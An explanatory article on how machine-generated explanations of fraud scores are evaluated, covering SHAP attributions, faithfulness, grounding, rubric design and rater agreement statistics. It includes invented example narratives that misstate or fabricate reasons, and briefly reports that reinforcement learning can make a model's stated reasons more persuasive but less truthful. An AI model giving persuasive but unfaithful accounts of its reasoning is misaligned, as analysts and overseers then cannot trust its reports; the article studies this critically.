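# How the Quality of Machine-Generated Explanations for Fraud Predictions Is Judged

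## What is a machine-generated explanation of a fraud prediction?

Banks, card companies, marketplaces and review sites use software to detect fraud, such as payments with stolen cards, accounts that pass on stolen money, and fake reviews. The part of the software that gives each case a fraud score or label is the fraud model. When a score is high enough, the case becomes an alert, and a human analyst reviews it and decides whether to block the payment, freeze the account or take no action. Some systems now also attach a machine-generated explanation to the alert. This is a few sentences, usually written by a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), that give reasons why the case looks suspicious.

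The main argument for machine-generated explanations is that they could save analysts time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, report that analysts at the Singapore bank OCBC can investigate about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases that its model for money mules (people whose accounts carry stolen funds) scores each week. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, cites an industry estimate that false alarms take up around 27% of the working hours of teams that fight financial crime. A paragraph that made it immediately clear why a score is high would save some of that time. But a language model can just as easily write a paragraph that reads well and gives the wrong reasons, and a reader who has only the paragraph cannot tell. Researchers ask people, and lately other language models, to score these texts for qualities such as relevance and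 coherence. How informative these quality scores are depends first on how the text was produced.

### From a payment to a paragraph

In an invented example, a card payment reaches a bank at 03:10. The amount is eight times the customer's 90-day mean, the bank first saw the device today, and the merchant's country differs from the card's. The account has been open for six years. The bank's fraud model, which adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees, estimates the probability of fraud at about 0.91. The bank reviews every payment that scores above 0.8, a cut-off OCBC also uses, so this payment becomes an alert.

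A bare 0.91 gives the analyst nowhere to start. So a second program breaks the score down into attributions, one number per input feature, each showing how much that feature raised or lowered the score. The commonest kind is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from a rule in game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP values add up to the model's output. For a fraud model of this type the output is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud, and the equation is

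$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $p$ is the probability of fraud, $\phi_0$ is the base value (the model's average output over a set of reference payments), and $\phi_1$ to $\phi_M$ are the contributions of the $M$ features. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. For the invented payment the sum looks like this:

| Feature | Contribution (log-odds) |
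|---|---|
| Base value | −3.0 |
| Amount eight times the customer's 90-day mean | +2.6 |
| Device first seen today | +1.7 |
| Merchant country differs from card country | +1.1 |
| Account open six years | −0.6 |
| Payment at 03:10 | +0.5 |
| Total | 2.3 |

The total corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2.3})$, or about 0.91, compared with about 0.05 for the base value alone. Adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the unusual amount multiplies the odds of fraud by about 13 ($e^{2.6}$), while the age of the account cuts them nearly in half.

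The individual contributions come from a thought experiment. Reveal the features to the model one at a time, note how far the output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average that movement over every possible order of arrival:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of features that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. Suppose a model has two features, and neither changes the output alone, but together they add 2. Each gets a contribution of 1. These contributions correctly sum to 2, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the features matter only in combination.

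Someone also has to decide what $v(S)$ means, because a fraud model normally has no setting for "device unknown". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review, restates Lundberg and Lee's proof that, once $v$ is fixed, SHAP values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions: a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. The review notes that the choice of $v$ remains open and has consequences. Two correct SHAP programs can therefore give different numbers for the same payment. The +1.7 for the device averages its effect over many combinations of this payment's features, so it does not mean that the log-odds would have been 0.6 if the payment had come from a familiar phone. The model's output for that other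 payment could be higher or lower.

Few analysts want to read a column of log-odds, so the system puts the largest contributions into a prompt, along with the names and values of the features, and instructs a language model to explain the alert in plain words without going beyond the list. The resulting text, called a narrative, appears beside the score when the analyst opens the alert. The three narratives below are invented examples of what the model might write about the invented payment.

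> Narrative A: The reason for the alert is the amount, which is 8 times the 90-day mean and raised the risk the most. The risk also rose because the device was first seen today and the merchant's country differs from the card's.

> Narrative B: The clearest warning sign is the time of the payment, 03:10. The account has been open for six years, which raises the risk further because fraudsters prize established accounts. The payment also came from a device that the bank first saw today.

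> Narrative C: This payment is eight times the customer's average over the past 90 days and came from a device first seen today. It also follows a run of small payments, a common sign that a thief is checking whether a stolen card still works. Together, these facts strongly suggest fraud.

### Faithfulness, grounding and plausibility

Explanation A is the only one of the three that contains nothing false about the score or the payment. It lists the three largest contributions to the score in the right order and gives the correct direction for each. Its wording is terse, while B and C could pass for a colleague's notes.

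The field usually describes explanations with two terms from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) separates the two further by defining plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

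B is plausible but unfaithful. It lists the hour first, although the hour contributed least to the prediction, so an analyst who trusts B will start by checking the wrong thing. It also presents the age of the account as a sign of fraud when it counted against fraud, and it omits the amount.

Grounding is a separate property. An explanation is grounded if the case record supports its factual claims. C is not grounded, because the record contains no run of small test payments. C is also unfaithful on that point, since the fraud model cannot have relied on payments that never reached it. But an explanation can be unfaithful even when it is grounded, as B is. Every fact about the case in B is in the record, including the payment's arrival at 03:10, the six-year-old account and the new device. An analyst could check B against the record and find nothing wrong, and would need the attributions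 to find the error, because the record has no information about how the fraud model used those facts.

Mistakes like B's do happen. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a system that predicts loan defaults, a task closely related to fraud detection, and had a small language model explain its attributions in prose. In the one case they audited, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000, and the scoring model put the chance of default at 94%. The size of the loan contributed by far the most to that score, but the narrative never mentioned it. Instead, it attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to put the money into a venture, all of which had lowered the score. Pratama and Tseng note that one case cannot show how often this happens, and a larger language model might do better. Still, they had told the language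 model to translate the evidence it got and infer nothing, and a casual reader would miss the errors.

None of these qualities determines whether an explanation is useful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do, as a separate quality to measure. Analysts might dislike A and still make better decisions with it. Whether they do has to be tested, because it can't be judged from the text alone.

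### Where the text comes from

In the example, one model scored the payment and another wrote the explanation. This is one of three arrangements in use, and "faithful" means something different in each.

**A language model narrates another model's attributions.** The narrative is faithful only if it matches the attributions and the attributions match the fraud model. Anyone with the list of attributions can check the first match feature by feature. The second match is weaker than the attributions' neat sum suggests. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scoring model's behaviour around a single case. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but the feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. A narrative that follows one method's list exactly could therefore look badly wrong when checked against the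 other's.

Even good attributions describe only how the model uses its features. In the same loan system, an earlier default ranked sixteenth of seventeen features because the lender's own loan grade, which ranked second, already took it into account. A narrative faithful to those rankings would leave out the earlier default, and an applicant might reasonably feel misled.

The writer of the narrative often sees the case record as well as the attributions, and can mix facts about the case with reasons for the prediction. Watson (2025), in *Explain First, Trust Later*, gave a language model the transaction statistics of suspicious Bitcoin wallets along with weights from GraphLIME, an attribution method for models that work on networks. For one wallet, the weights were 0.994 for its number of connections, 0.994 for the median amount received and zero for the total sent. The narrative correctly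 named the first two as the main reasons for the flag. It then added that the wallet had sent exactly as much as it had received, a possible sign of money laundering. The amounts do match in the statistics (5,159.84 bitcoin each way), so the claim is grounded, and an investigator may well want to know it. But according to GraphLIME's weights, it played no part in the flag, and the narrative doesn't tell the reader this. Watson calls the system's explanations "believable", which is a judgement of plausibility, and reports no test of faithfulness.

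**In a self-explanation, the same language model makes the prediction and explains it.** Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, had language models read a description of a transaction and return a risk score from 1 to 5 with a brief explanation. There is no separate list of attributions to check such an explanation against. It is faithful only if the reasons it states are the ones that led the model to its prediction.

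The text of an explanation is little help in judging whether it is right, as an example from Tan and colleagues shows. A fraudulent payment of about $12 came with a Gmail address, a credit card and no billing region. Without examples of past transactions, the model gave the payment a 2 and explained that small amounts are typical of legitimate purchases and that Gmail is a reputable provider. When Tan and colleagues added similar past transactions with their known outcomes, the same model gave it a 4 and cited the Gmail address, the credit card and the small amount as signs of fraud. Either explanation could convince a reader. Another model they tested, Gemma 3, often relied on the share of frauds among the past cases it was shown. If a model does this but its explanation cites email addresses and card types, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. Tan and colleagues warn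 against reading these explanations as causal.

The order in which a model writes its score and its reasons also matters. In the example above, the score comes first, so the reasons written after it cannot have influenced it, although the model may have worked through similar reasons beforehand without showing them. In *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026), the model gives its reasons before its verdict, so they can influence the verdict but do not necessarily do so. The same paper reports that training can make a model's reasons more persuasive but less truthful if the reward does not penalise fabrication.

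Some systems combine narration and self-explanation. Sharma gave a language model the score of a conventional fraud model, its largest SHAP values and several other kinds of evidence, and asked for a new verdict with a written rationale. On a balanced sample of difficult cases, the language model was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the fraud model alone. In most cases where the two disagreed, the language model replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent rationale each time. An analyst who sees the original score next to that rationale could easily think it explains the score, when it explains the language model's verdict.

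**A language model receives a label and has to justify it.** *FRACTION* (Soh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a review or a company account and its label, "risky" or "not risky". The system looks through related records, such as other reviews by the same user, and writes a structured report supporting the label. It never uses a fraud model, so even if one assigned the label, the system has no access to the factors behind that decision.

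The labelling rule is public for one of Soh and colleagues' three datasets. A product review is labelled risky if it has at least one helpfulness vote and fewer than half of its votes are positive. A report may give good reasons based on the wording of the review and on its neighbours, but the label came from a count of votes. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu on this confusion between an accurate description of how a model decided and a good argument for the right answer, which has nothing to do with any model's decision process. Soh and colleagues score their reports for "faithfulness", which they define as whether the observed evidence supports the factual claims. That property is called grounding here, and it is what their set-up allows them to check.

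In the invented payment example, if the language model had received only the case record and the label "fraud" and had written narrative B, nobody could call B unfaithful. Its remark about the account's age would be a debatable argument, opening with the hour would be a matter of taste, and every fact it cites would match the record. C would still fail because it mentions test payments that are not in the record.

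## What do relevance and coherence mean when an explanation is scored?

Two raters could fairly give narrative B different scores for relevance if they check it against different things. One who uses the case record will find that every fact in it belongs to this payment and could give it 5 out of 5, while one who has the attributions will see that it gets the reasons for the fraud score wrong and could give it a 2. Coherence is no clearer, and researchers often score both properties under other names, such as appropriateness, consistency or plausibility. Readers therefore have to look up how a study defines a property to know what its scores mean.

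### Relevant to what?

An explanation is relevant to the case record if it is about this payment rather than fraud in general. "Criminals often shop online with stolen cards" is true, but it would fit thousands of other alerts. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations of scam messages for appropriateness and gives the lowest mark to those that are irrelevant or poorly matched to their context. Narrative B would score well on such a scale.

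Relevance to the features that drove the score is stricter. Zhang and colleagues made it part of factual accuracy, one of the four criteria they used at OCBC, by requiring every feature a narrative cites to be among the ten with the largest SHAP values. Another criterion, completeness, depends on the case rather than the attributions. It covers the signals an analyst would expect to see, especially values above the 90th percentile of the training data. The two criteria can conflict. If a customer's transfers abroad are at the 95th percentile but rank fifteenth among the attributions, a narrative loses marks for factual accuracy if it mentions them and for completeness if it omits them.

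Analysts also think in terms of known fraud patterns, such as money that passes straight through an account or a dormant account that suddenly becomes active. The bank's typology plausibility criterion therefore requires each warning sign to link a real pattern in the data to a recognised type of mule behaviour. These links are useful to an investigator, but a fraud model may rely on something that fits no known pattern. In OCBC's model, the customer's age is the most influential feature overall, and older customers tend to get higher scores. A narrative that faithfully reported "the customer is 71" as the main reason would probably score poorly on typology plausibility.

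Finally, an explanation can be relevant to what the analyst does next, such as phoning the customer or freezing the account. None of the three invented narratives suggests anything to check. The bank's actionability criterion comes close to this sense of relevance, but it measures whether analysts can paste the text into their write-up without rewording it, which doesn't necessarily mean the text helps them decide what to do.

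### A relevance score for something else

*Trust Triangle* (2026), a study of credit-card fraud, reports a "relevance score" above 0.7 for the documents its system retrieves. The system matches a payment's unusual features to seven predefined types of fraud, uses the keywords for each type to search a knowledge base, and keeps the three passages with the highest relevance scores. A language model writes the explanatory report after this step, so the score cannot describe what the report contains.

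The study's worked example shows that a high score does not guarantee an accurate explanation. A payment of about ten times the median purchase matched all seven fraud types, and the retrieved passages all scored above 0.7. Yet the finished report says that a high amount in an offline transaction may point to large cash purchases, although this was an online card payment. It also mentions abnormal timing, but the dataset has no feature for time. The report puts the amount's contribution to the risk at 32.0%, which matches the amount's importance across the whole dataset, while the system's own calculation for this payment gives 95.3%. *Trust Triangle* describes its reports as coherent but gives no ratings of them, and leaves studies with fraud analysts to future work.

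### Coherent in what way?

At its least demanding, coherence means that an explanation reads smoothly. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) studies narratives that language models write from SHAP values, though not for fraud. It uses "coherence" to cover fluency, grammar and logical flow, but notes that other researchers apply "fluency" to single sentences and "coherence" to how sentences fit together. In one example, a narrative about a student's chance of passing an exam uses "However" to join two factors that both lower that chance, and a second language model that checks coherence recommends "In addition" instead.

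A text can flow well and still contradict itself. Another of the student narratives describes the father's job as the most influential factor and adds that it "slightly" raised the chance of passing. The checking model flags this as a contradiction and recommends deleting "slightly". But if every factor has a small effect, the most influential one does too. The edit then makes the text seem more coherent by removing a true statement about the size of the effect.

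Coherence can also mean that the reasons support the conclusion. Narrative C is coherent in this sense, because a run of small test payments would have justified suspicion if it had happened. Agreement with the label is different, because a text can agree with the label "fraud" without giving any reasons. Soh and colleagues score this agreement as "consistency".

Fit with existing beliefs is the sense that depends most on the reader. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) defines plausibility as logical coherence and consistency with established knowledge. An analyst who has seen criminals take over old accounts may find B's remark about the six-year-old account sensible, while a colleague who finds a long history reassuring may find it odd. Fit with expert knowledge is worth measuring because a strange explanation deserves a second look. But a poor fit doesn't always mean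 a poor explanation, since a faithful explanation of a fraud model's scores should look absurd if the model has learned something absurd.

The table sets out the criteria in these studies and the sense of relevance or coherence that each one captures.

| Study | Criterion | Definition | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Factual accuracy | Values and descriptions match the input; cited features are among the ten largest attributions | Relevance to the features that drove the score, plus accuracy |
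| Zhang and colleagues | Typology plausibility | Each warning sign links real data to a recognised mule pattern | Relevance to a known fraud pattern |
| Zhang and colleagues | Completeness | The text covers the signals an analyst would expect, especially extreme values | Relevance to the case record |
| Zhang and colleagues | Actionability | Warning signs are distinct, tied to data and ready for the analyst's write-up | Relevance to the analyst's next step |
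| Soh and colleagues | Faithfulness | Observed evidence supports the factual claims | Neither; this is grounding |
| Soh and colleagues | Graph grounding | The report uses related records and their links correctly | Neither; this is grounding |
| Soh and colleagues | Helpfulness | The report is useful to a human reviewer | Relevance to the analyst's next step |
| Soh and colleagues | Consistency | The report agrees with the label | Coherence as agreement with the label |
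| Soh and colleagues | Conciseness | The report avoids redundant and irrelevant content | Relevance, with no statement of relevance to what |
| An and colleagues | Appropriateness | The explanation suits the message's content and context | Relevance to the case record |
| An and colleagues | Perceived evidence grounding | The explanation refers to specific cues in the message | Relevance to the case record |
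| An and colleagues | Reasoning support | Explicit reasoning connects the cues to the detector's intended risk assessment | Coherence as support for the conclusion and agreement with the label |
| An and colleagues | Clarity | The explanation is easy to read and understand | Coherence as readable flow |
| An and colleagues | Helpfulness | The explanation helps the user understand why the message is risky | Relevance to the reader's decision |
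| He and Martens | Coherence | Fluency, grammar and logical flow | Coherence as readable flow and absence of contradiction |
| Bilal and colleagues | Plausibility | Logical coherence and consistency with established knowledge | Coherence as absence of contradiction and fit with prior belief |
| *Trust Triangle* | Relevance score | A retrieval score for passages from a knowledge base | Neither; it describes the retrieved documents |

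Only the bank's factual accuracy criterion refers to the fraud model's attributions. An explanation could get full marks on every other criterion in the table and still give the wrong reasons for the score.

### From a criterion to a number

Some researchers have tried to measure coherence without raters, for example by using perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the words of a text. The researchers He and Martens tried this in a pilot, but they found only negligible differences between the original and revised narratives and couldn't interpret those differences. They also decided against using a language model as a judge, because its scores can be inconsistent and depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. They read examples themselves instead and didn't score coherence.

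Most studies use a rubric, and each item in a good rubric measures only one property. On the helpfulness scale that An and colleagues use, an explanation scores 2 if it mentions the risk but "lacks clarity or relevance". Anyone trying to improve the system would need to know whether the text was unclear or irrelevant, and they couldn't tell from the score.

Each level also needs a description, or one rater will give a 4 where another gives a 3. An and colleagues describe all five levels of every scale, but raters can still interpret terms such as "moderately" and "mostly" differently. Descriptions based on something raters can count leave less room for interpretation.

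The rubric must also specify what evidence the rater may see. The raters of the scam explanations saw the message and the explanation but not the cues that the detector had relied on. An and colleagues call their criterion *perceived* evidence grounding because the raters could judge only whether an explanation referred to the message. In the invented example, a rater without the attributions would have to guess which features mattered. The payment's time, three in the morning, would seem a very plausible guess, and the rater would give B a high mark for making the same mistake.

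In the two scales below, relevance concerns the features that drove the score. The "main features" are the amount, the new device and the foreign merchant, which made the three largest contributions. When scoring relevance, the rater has the list of attributions. Coherence concerns how fully the text connects its reasons to the conclusion that the payment is suspicious. When scoring coherence, the rater sees only the explanation and takes its facts as true.

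| Score | Relevance to the features that drove the score | Coherence as support for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reason concerns a main feature | No reason supports the conclusion |
| 2 | Some reasons do, but fewer than half | Some reasons support the conclusion and others don't |
| 3 | Half of the reasons do | Every reason supports the conclusion, but the text never explains how |
| 4 | More than half do, but not all | Every reason supports the conclusion, and the text explains how for at least one |
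| 5 | All of the reasons do | Every reason supports the conclusion, and the text explains how for each |

All three reasons in A concern main features, so it gets a 5 for relevance. It gets only a 3 for coherence, because it never explains why a new device or a foreign merchant is suspicious. B's reasons are the hour, the account's age and the device. Only the device is a main feature, so B gets a 2 for relevance. It gets a 4 for coherence, because it gives an argument, though a false one, about established accounts. C gets a 4 for relevance, because it cites the amount and the device, and a 4 for coherence, because it explains what small test payments would mean.

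| Narrative | Relevance | Coherence | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A and C have the same mean score, although the test payments in C are invented. On the relevance scale, they count as one stray reason among three, and coherence is scored as if they were true. To catch the invention, the rubric would need a separate item for grounding, and the rater would need the case record. The mean is also questionable because it assumes that one point represents the same difference in quality everywhere on both scales, which the scale descriptions don't establish.

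The relevance scale also doesn't catch omissions or errors about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. A narrative that named only the new device would get a 5, and so would a version of A that claimed the large amount had *lowered* the risk. Each problem needs its own item. The coherence scale is arguably unfair to A, since an experienced analyst doesn't need to be told why a payment of eight times the usual amount is suspicious, though a bank customer might.

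### When the label is wrong

It makes sense to score agreement with the label, because a report that argued for a reviewer's innocence under the heading "risky" would confuse whoever had to act on it. But agreement is easy to achieve. When Soh and colleagues gave a language model only a Yelp review and its label, without related records, its reports averaged 3.94 out of 5 for consistency and 1.93 for factual support.

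The consistency criterion becomes harmful when the label is wrong. In the Amazon data that Soh and colleagues use, the label comes from helpfulness votes, so an honest but unpopular review can count as risky. A report that describes the review's wording as sinister then gets a high mark for consistency because it matches the label, while a report that correctly describes the review as harmless gets a low one. Consistency makes up only a tenth of the total score, which limits the damage, but Soh and colleagues also use that total to select the reports they train their own model on.

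Suppose the invented payment was a false alarm, and the customer was on holiday, had just bought a new phone and was paying for a hotel. Narrative A lists a large amount, a new device and a foreign merchant, and an analyst might well recognise a holiday. Narrative C adds the test payments and the conclusion that the facts "strongly suggest fraud". Both agree with the label, but C makes a stronger case for it, so the mistake is harder to notice. Checking agreement with the label can't distinguish the two, because even a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction gives the reasons that led to it.

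Missed frauds raise the same problem. Tan and colleagues recorded a case in which the model gave a fraudulent $12 payment a low risk score. The explanation, that small amounts are typical of legitimate purchases, agreed perfectly with that score.

Studies that rate only correct predictions can't detect any of this. An and colleagues kept only the scams that their detector had classified correctly, to study the explanations separately from the detector's errors. One of their examples is a message that reports a suspended bank account and asks the recipient to update its details. An explanation that calls this a routine security procedure deserves a low mark, because the message is a scam. If the detector had wrongly flagged a genuine message from the bank, the same explanation would have been right, but it would still have lost marks for reasoning support because it weakened the detector's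 assessment.

The 20 alerts that Zhang and colleagues used to compare narratives also all involved confirmed mules, but about 11% of the alerts their analysts reviewed in practice were false. A high typology plausibility score for a false alert would mean that the narrative had matched an innocent customer's transactions to a known criminal pattern.

A safer rubric would replace the agreement criterion with a yes-or-no check that the explanation states the prediction correctly, and give no extra marks for defending the prediction. Raters should score explanations of false alarms and missed frauds as well as those of correct predictions. If explanations of false alarms score as high as explanations of real frauds, an analyst can't treat a good explanation as a sign that the alert is right.

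## How do human raters score explanations, and how far do they agree?

In a rating study, several people independently score the same explanations against a rubric. Papers usually lead with the average score, which doesn't show how far the raters agreed. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six money-laundering investigators rated suspicious activity reports that an AI system had drafted, and their scores for completeness averaged 70%. All six might have found the drafts fairly complete, or three might have scored them far higher than the other three. A fraud team would want to know which before relying on such drafts, and also how the researchers chose the drafts and the raters.

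### How a rating study works

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of answers to people's questions about a model's predictions of credit or diabetes risk, one from fixed templates and the other written by a language model. A study of fraud explanations would follow much the same steps.

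Researchers first choose which cases to show raters. Feustel and colleagues took 20 excerpts from real conversations, five for each of four kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals (statements of how changing the input would change the prediction). Using a fixed number of each kind ensures that raters see enough of the rare ones, which in a fraud study would include explanations of false alarms and missed frauds. However, researchers often leave out wrong predictions, as in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a study of predicting which laws apply to a legal case.

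In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) had three people check 28 passages of reasoning in which language models decided whether synthetic bank transactions were part of a money-laundering scheme. In seven of the passages, a model had wrongly flagged an innocent transaction. One check was whether the passage cited structural signs of laundering, such as money fanning out from one account to many. The raters gave a pass 81% of the time when the model had correctly identified laundering and 57% of the time when it had raised a false alarm. With seven passages in each group, the gap could be due to chance, but arguments for false alarms clearly can pass a check like this.

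Fraud analysts know what they need from an explanation, but their time is expensive, so researchers often use colleagues or students as raters instead. Feustel and colleagues recruited nine AI experts and eleven laypeople, which let them compare the two groups.

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote which text, because they may favour one they have heard of. Even with the names removed, they may identify a system from its wording. Feustel and colleagues randomised the order of the two answers, but some template answers contained phrases such as "as you can see in the graph", so an attentive rater could soon learn to recognise those answers.

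The order of the cases should be random too, since raters may tire as they go, and a mediocre text looks better after a bad one. If raters are also asked for their own opinion of a case, they should give it before they read the explanation. Shajalal, Atabuzzaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do the Explanations Make Sense?*, asked 12 students how genuine three online reviews seemed, highlighted the words that had most influenced a fake-review detector, and asked again. Comparing the scores from before and after showed that 12 of the 36 had changed, seven of them towards "genuine", although all three reviews were fake.

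In many studies, the raters then hold a calibration round, in which they score a few practice texts and discuss their differences. Feustel and colleagues instead gave their raters written guidelines and worked examples to consult throughout. Raters had to treat any information missing from the supplied context as incorrect, however plausible it seemed. Under that rule, narrative C would lose marks for its invented test payments.

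Calibration matters because people can read the same rubric differently. When Nitarach and colleagues' raters checked passages for structural signs, a language-processing researcher passed 54% of them, a junior money-laundering specialist 96% and a senior one 68%. The researcher failed passages that had labelled an illicit transaction legitimate, while the specialists gave credit for the signs regardless of the verdict. Both readings are reasonable, and one more sentence in the rubric might have settled which one to use. But agreement reached that way shows only that the raters follow the same convention, which could still be a bad one.

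Some studies include duplicate texts to check whether raters score the same text consistently, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes. Missing scores are common. Because of technical faults in Feustel and colleagues' questionnaire, only three experts and four laypeople scored all 20 cases without omissions, and extra raters had to supply the missing scores.

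### The ratings at OCBC

Zhang and colleagues used a rating study to choose the language model that would write the bank's narratives. They tested three models that the bank could run on its own hardware, giving each the same prompt and the same 20 alerts. "Blinded independent evaluators" then scored the 60 narratives from 1 to 5 on the bank's four criteria.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Typology plausibility | Completeness | Actionability |
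|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.90 | 3.35 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 3.65 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.80 | 2.60 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS, which scored highest for factual accuracy and was also the fastest. The choice depends on how much weight accuracy gets, because GPT-OSS and Qwen have almost the same mean across the four scores (3.49 and 3.41). Qwen scored higher for completeness, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its listing more warning signs per alert (3.35, compared with 2.80 for GPT-OSS). But Gemma listed the most (3.55) and scored lowest of the three for completeness, so a longer list doesn't necessarily cover the signals an analyst would expect.

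The most common errors involved numbers. All three models exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. The values are in log-odds, so overstating the foreign merchant's 1.1 as 11 in the invented payment would turn a tripling of the odds of fraud into a 60,000-fold increase. The models also misinterpreted credit-to-debit ratios, which compare the money entering an account with the money leaving it. Qwen invented SHAP values and made mistakes about percentiles more often than GPT-OSS did.

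Some errors are hard to spot without the input data. In one narrative that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the language model wrote that "the entity" had been around for over 32 years and that this, together with a recent surge in activity, could indicate an attempt to use established accounts for crime. A rater without the list of features could not tell whether the 32 years was the length of the customer's relationship with the bank or the customer's age, in which case the remark about established accounts would be nonsense.

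Zhang and colleagues don't report how many evaluators there were or how far they agreed, in either the main text or the appendices. All twelve mean scores are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each were the average of 20 whole numbers. If the table averaged two evaluators' scores, about half of the means should fall between those multiples. Unless someone rounded the means, each narrative probably went into the table with a single score, which may have come from one evaluator or from a discussion among several. In either case, the published figures can't show whether another evaluator would have given GPT-OSS a mean of 4.20.

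The 20 alerts included no false alarms. The bank could collect ratings for false alarms fairly easily, because its software already lets experts rate the narratives they see during their normal work, but Zhang and colleagues report no scores from the software.

### What 20 alerts can show

Another 20 alerts would have given slightly different averages. The usual 95% margin of error for a mean is

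$$t \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $n$ is the number of cases and $t$ is a multiplier that depends on $n$ (2.09 for 20 cases). Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviations, but 1 is a reasonable assumption for a five-point scale. The margin is then $2.09 \times 1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.47. GPT-OSS's true average for factual accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 3.73 to 4.67, and Qwen's from 3.18 to 4.12.

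The overlap between these ranges doesn't by itself show that the difference between the models is due to chance. Both models explained the same 20 alerts, and some alerts are harder to explain than others, so the right comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's for each alert. The precision of this comparison depends on the correlation $r$ between the two sets of scores. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the differences have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With no correlation, the margin of error for the average difference is about 0.66, so the observed gap of 0.55 could be due to chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 0.47, slightly less than the gap. The paper doesn't give the correlation, so readers can't tell whether the gap exceeds the margin of error.

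GPT-OSS scored 1.65 points higher than Gemma in factual accuracy, a gap too large to be chance on any of these assumptions. Qwen scored only 0.40 points higher than GPT-OSS in completeness, which is within the margin in both calculations. Based on the ratings, the bank therefore has a good reason to reject Gemma and a weaker one to prefer GPT-OSS to Qwen, although GPT-OSS was also faster.

The bank would need about four times as many alerts to halve the margin of error. Adding raters wouldn't have the same effect. If five people score the same 20 alerts, the study has 100 scores per model for each criterion, and the averages depend less on any one person's taste. But the study still covers only 20 customers, and the next customer may have an unusual pattern of transactions that the language model describes badly.

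### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts that two raters put in the same category. It can be misleading when nearly all the texts belong in one category. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 explanations is relevant:

| | Rater 2: relevant | Rater 2: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: relevant** | 88 | 5 |
| **Rater 1: irrelevant** | 5 | 2 |

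The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 texts, which is only slightly more than chance would produce. Each calls 93 texts relevant, and if they had picked those 93 at random, they would have agreed on about 87.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this level:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In the example, $p_e = 0.93^2 + 0.07^2 \approx 0.87$, so

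$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.8698}{1 - 0.8698} \approx 0.23$$

If the raters had instead agreed on 45 relevant and 45 irrelevant texts and disagreed on the other 10, with each rating 5 of those relevant, they would again have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80.

Kappa was 0.23 because the raters agreed on only two of the 12 texts that at least one of them called irrelevant. This doesn't mean they were careless, but the disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to use the ratings to catch bad explanations. One changed rating could also shift kappa considerably because so few texts are involved. If the raters had agreed that one more of the disputed texts was irrelevant, kappa would have been 0.35.

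The same problem affects real studies. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), two annotators read 228 fraud reports and marked the manipulation tactics the criminals used. Their average kappa was 0.68, but it was only 0.48 and 0.49 for two tactics with fewer than 30 positive cases each. Nitarach and colleagues report a more extreme example. When checking whether passages mentioned features of the transactions, all three raters agreed on 27 of 28 passages, yet kappa was −0.01. On another check, every rater passed every passage, and kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

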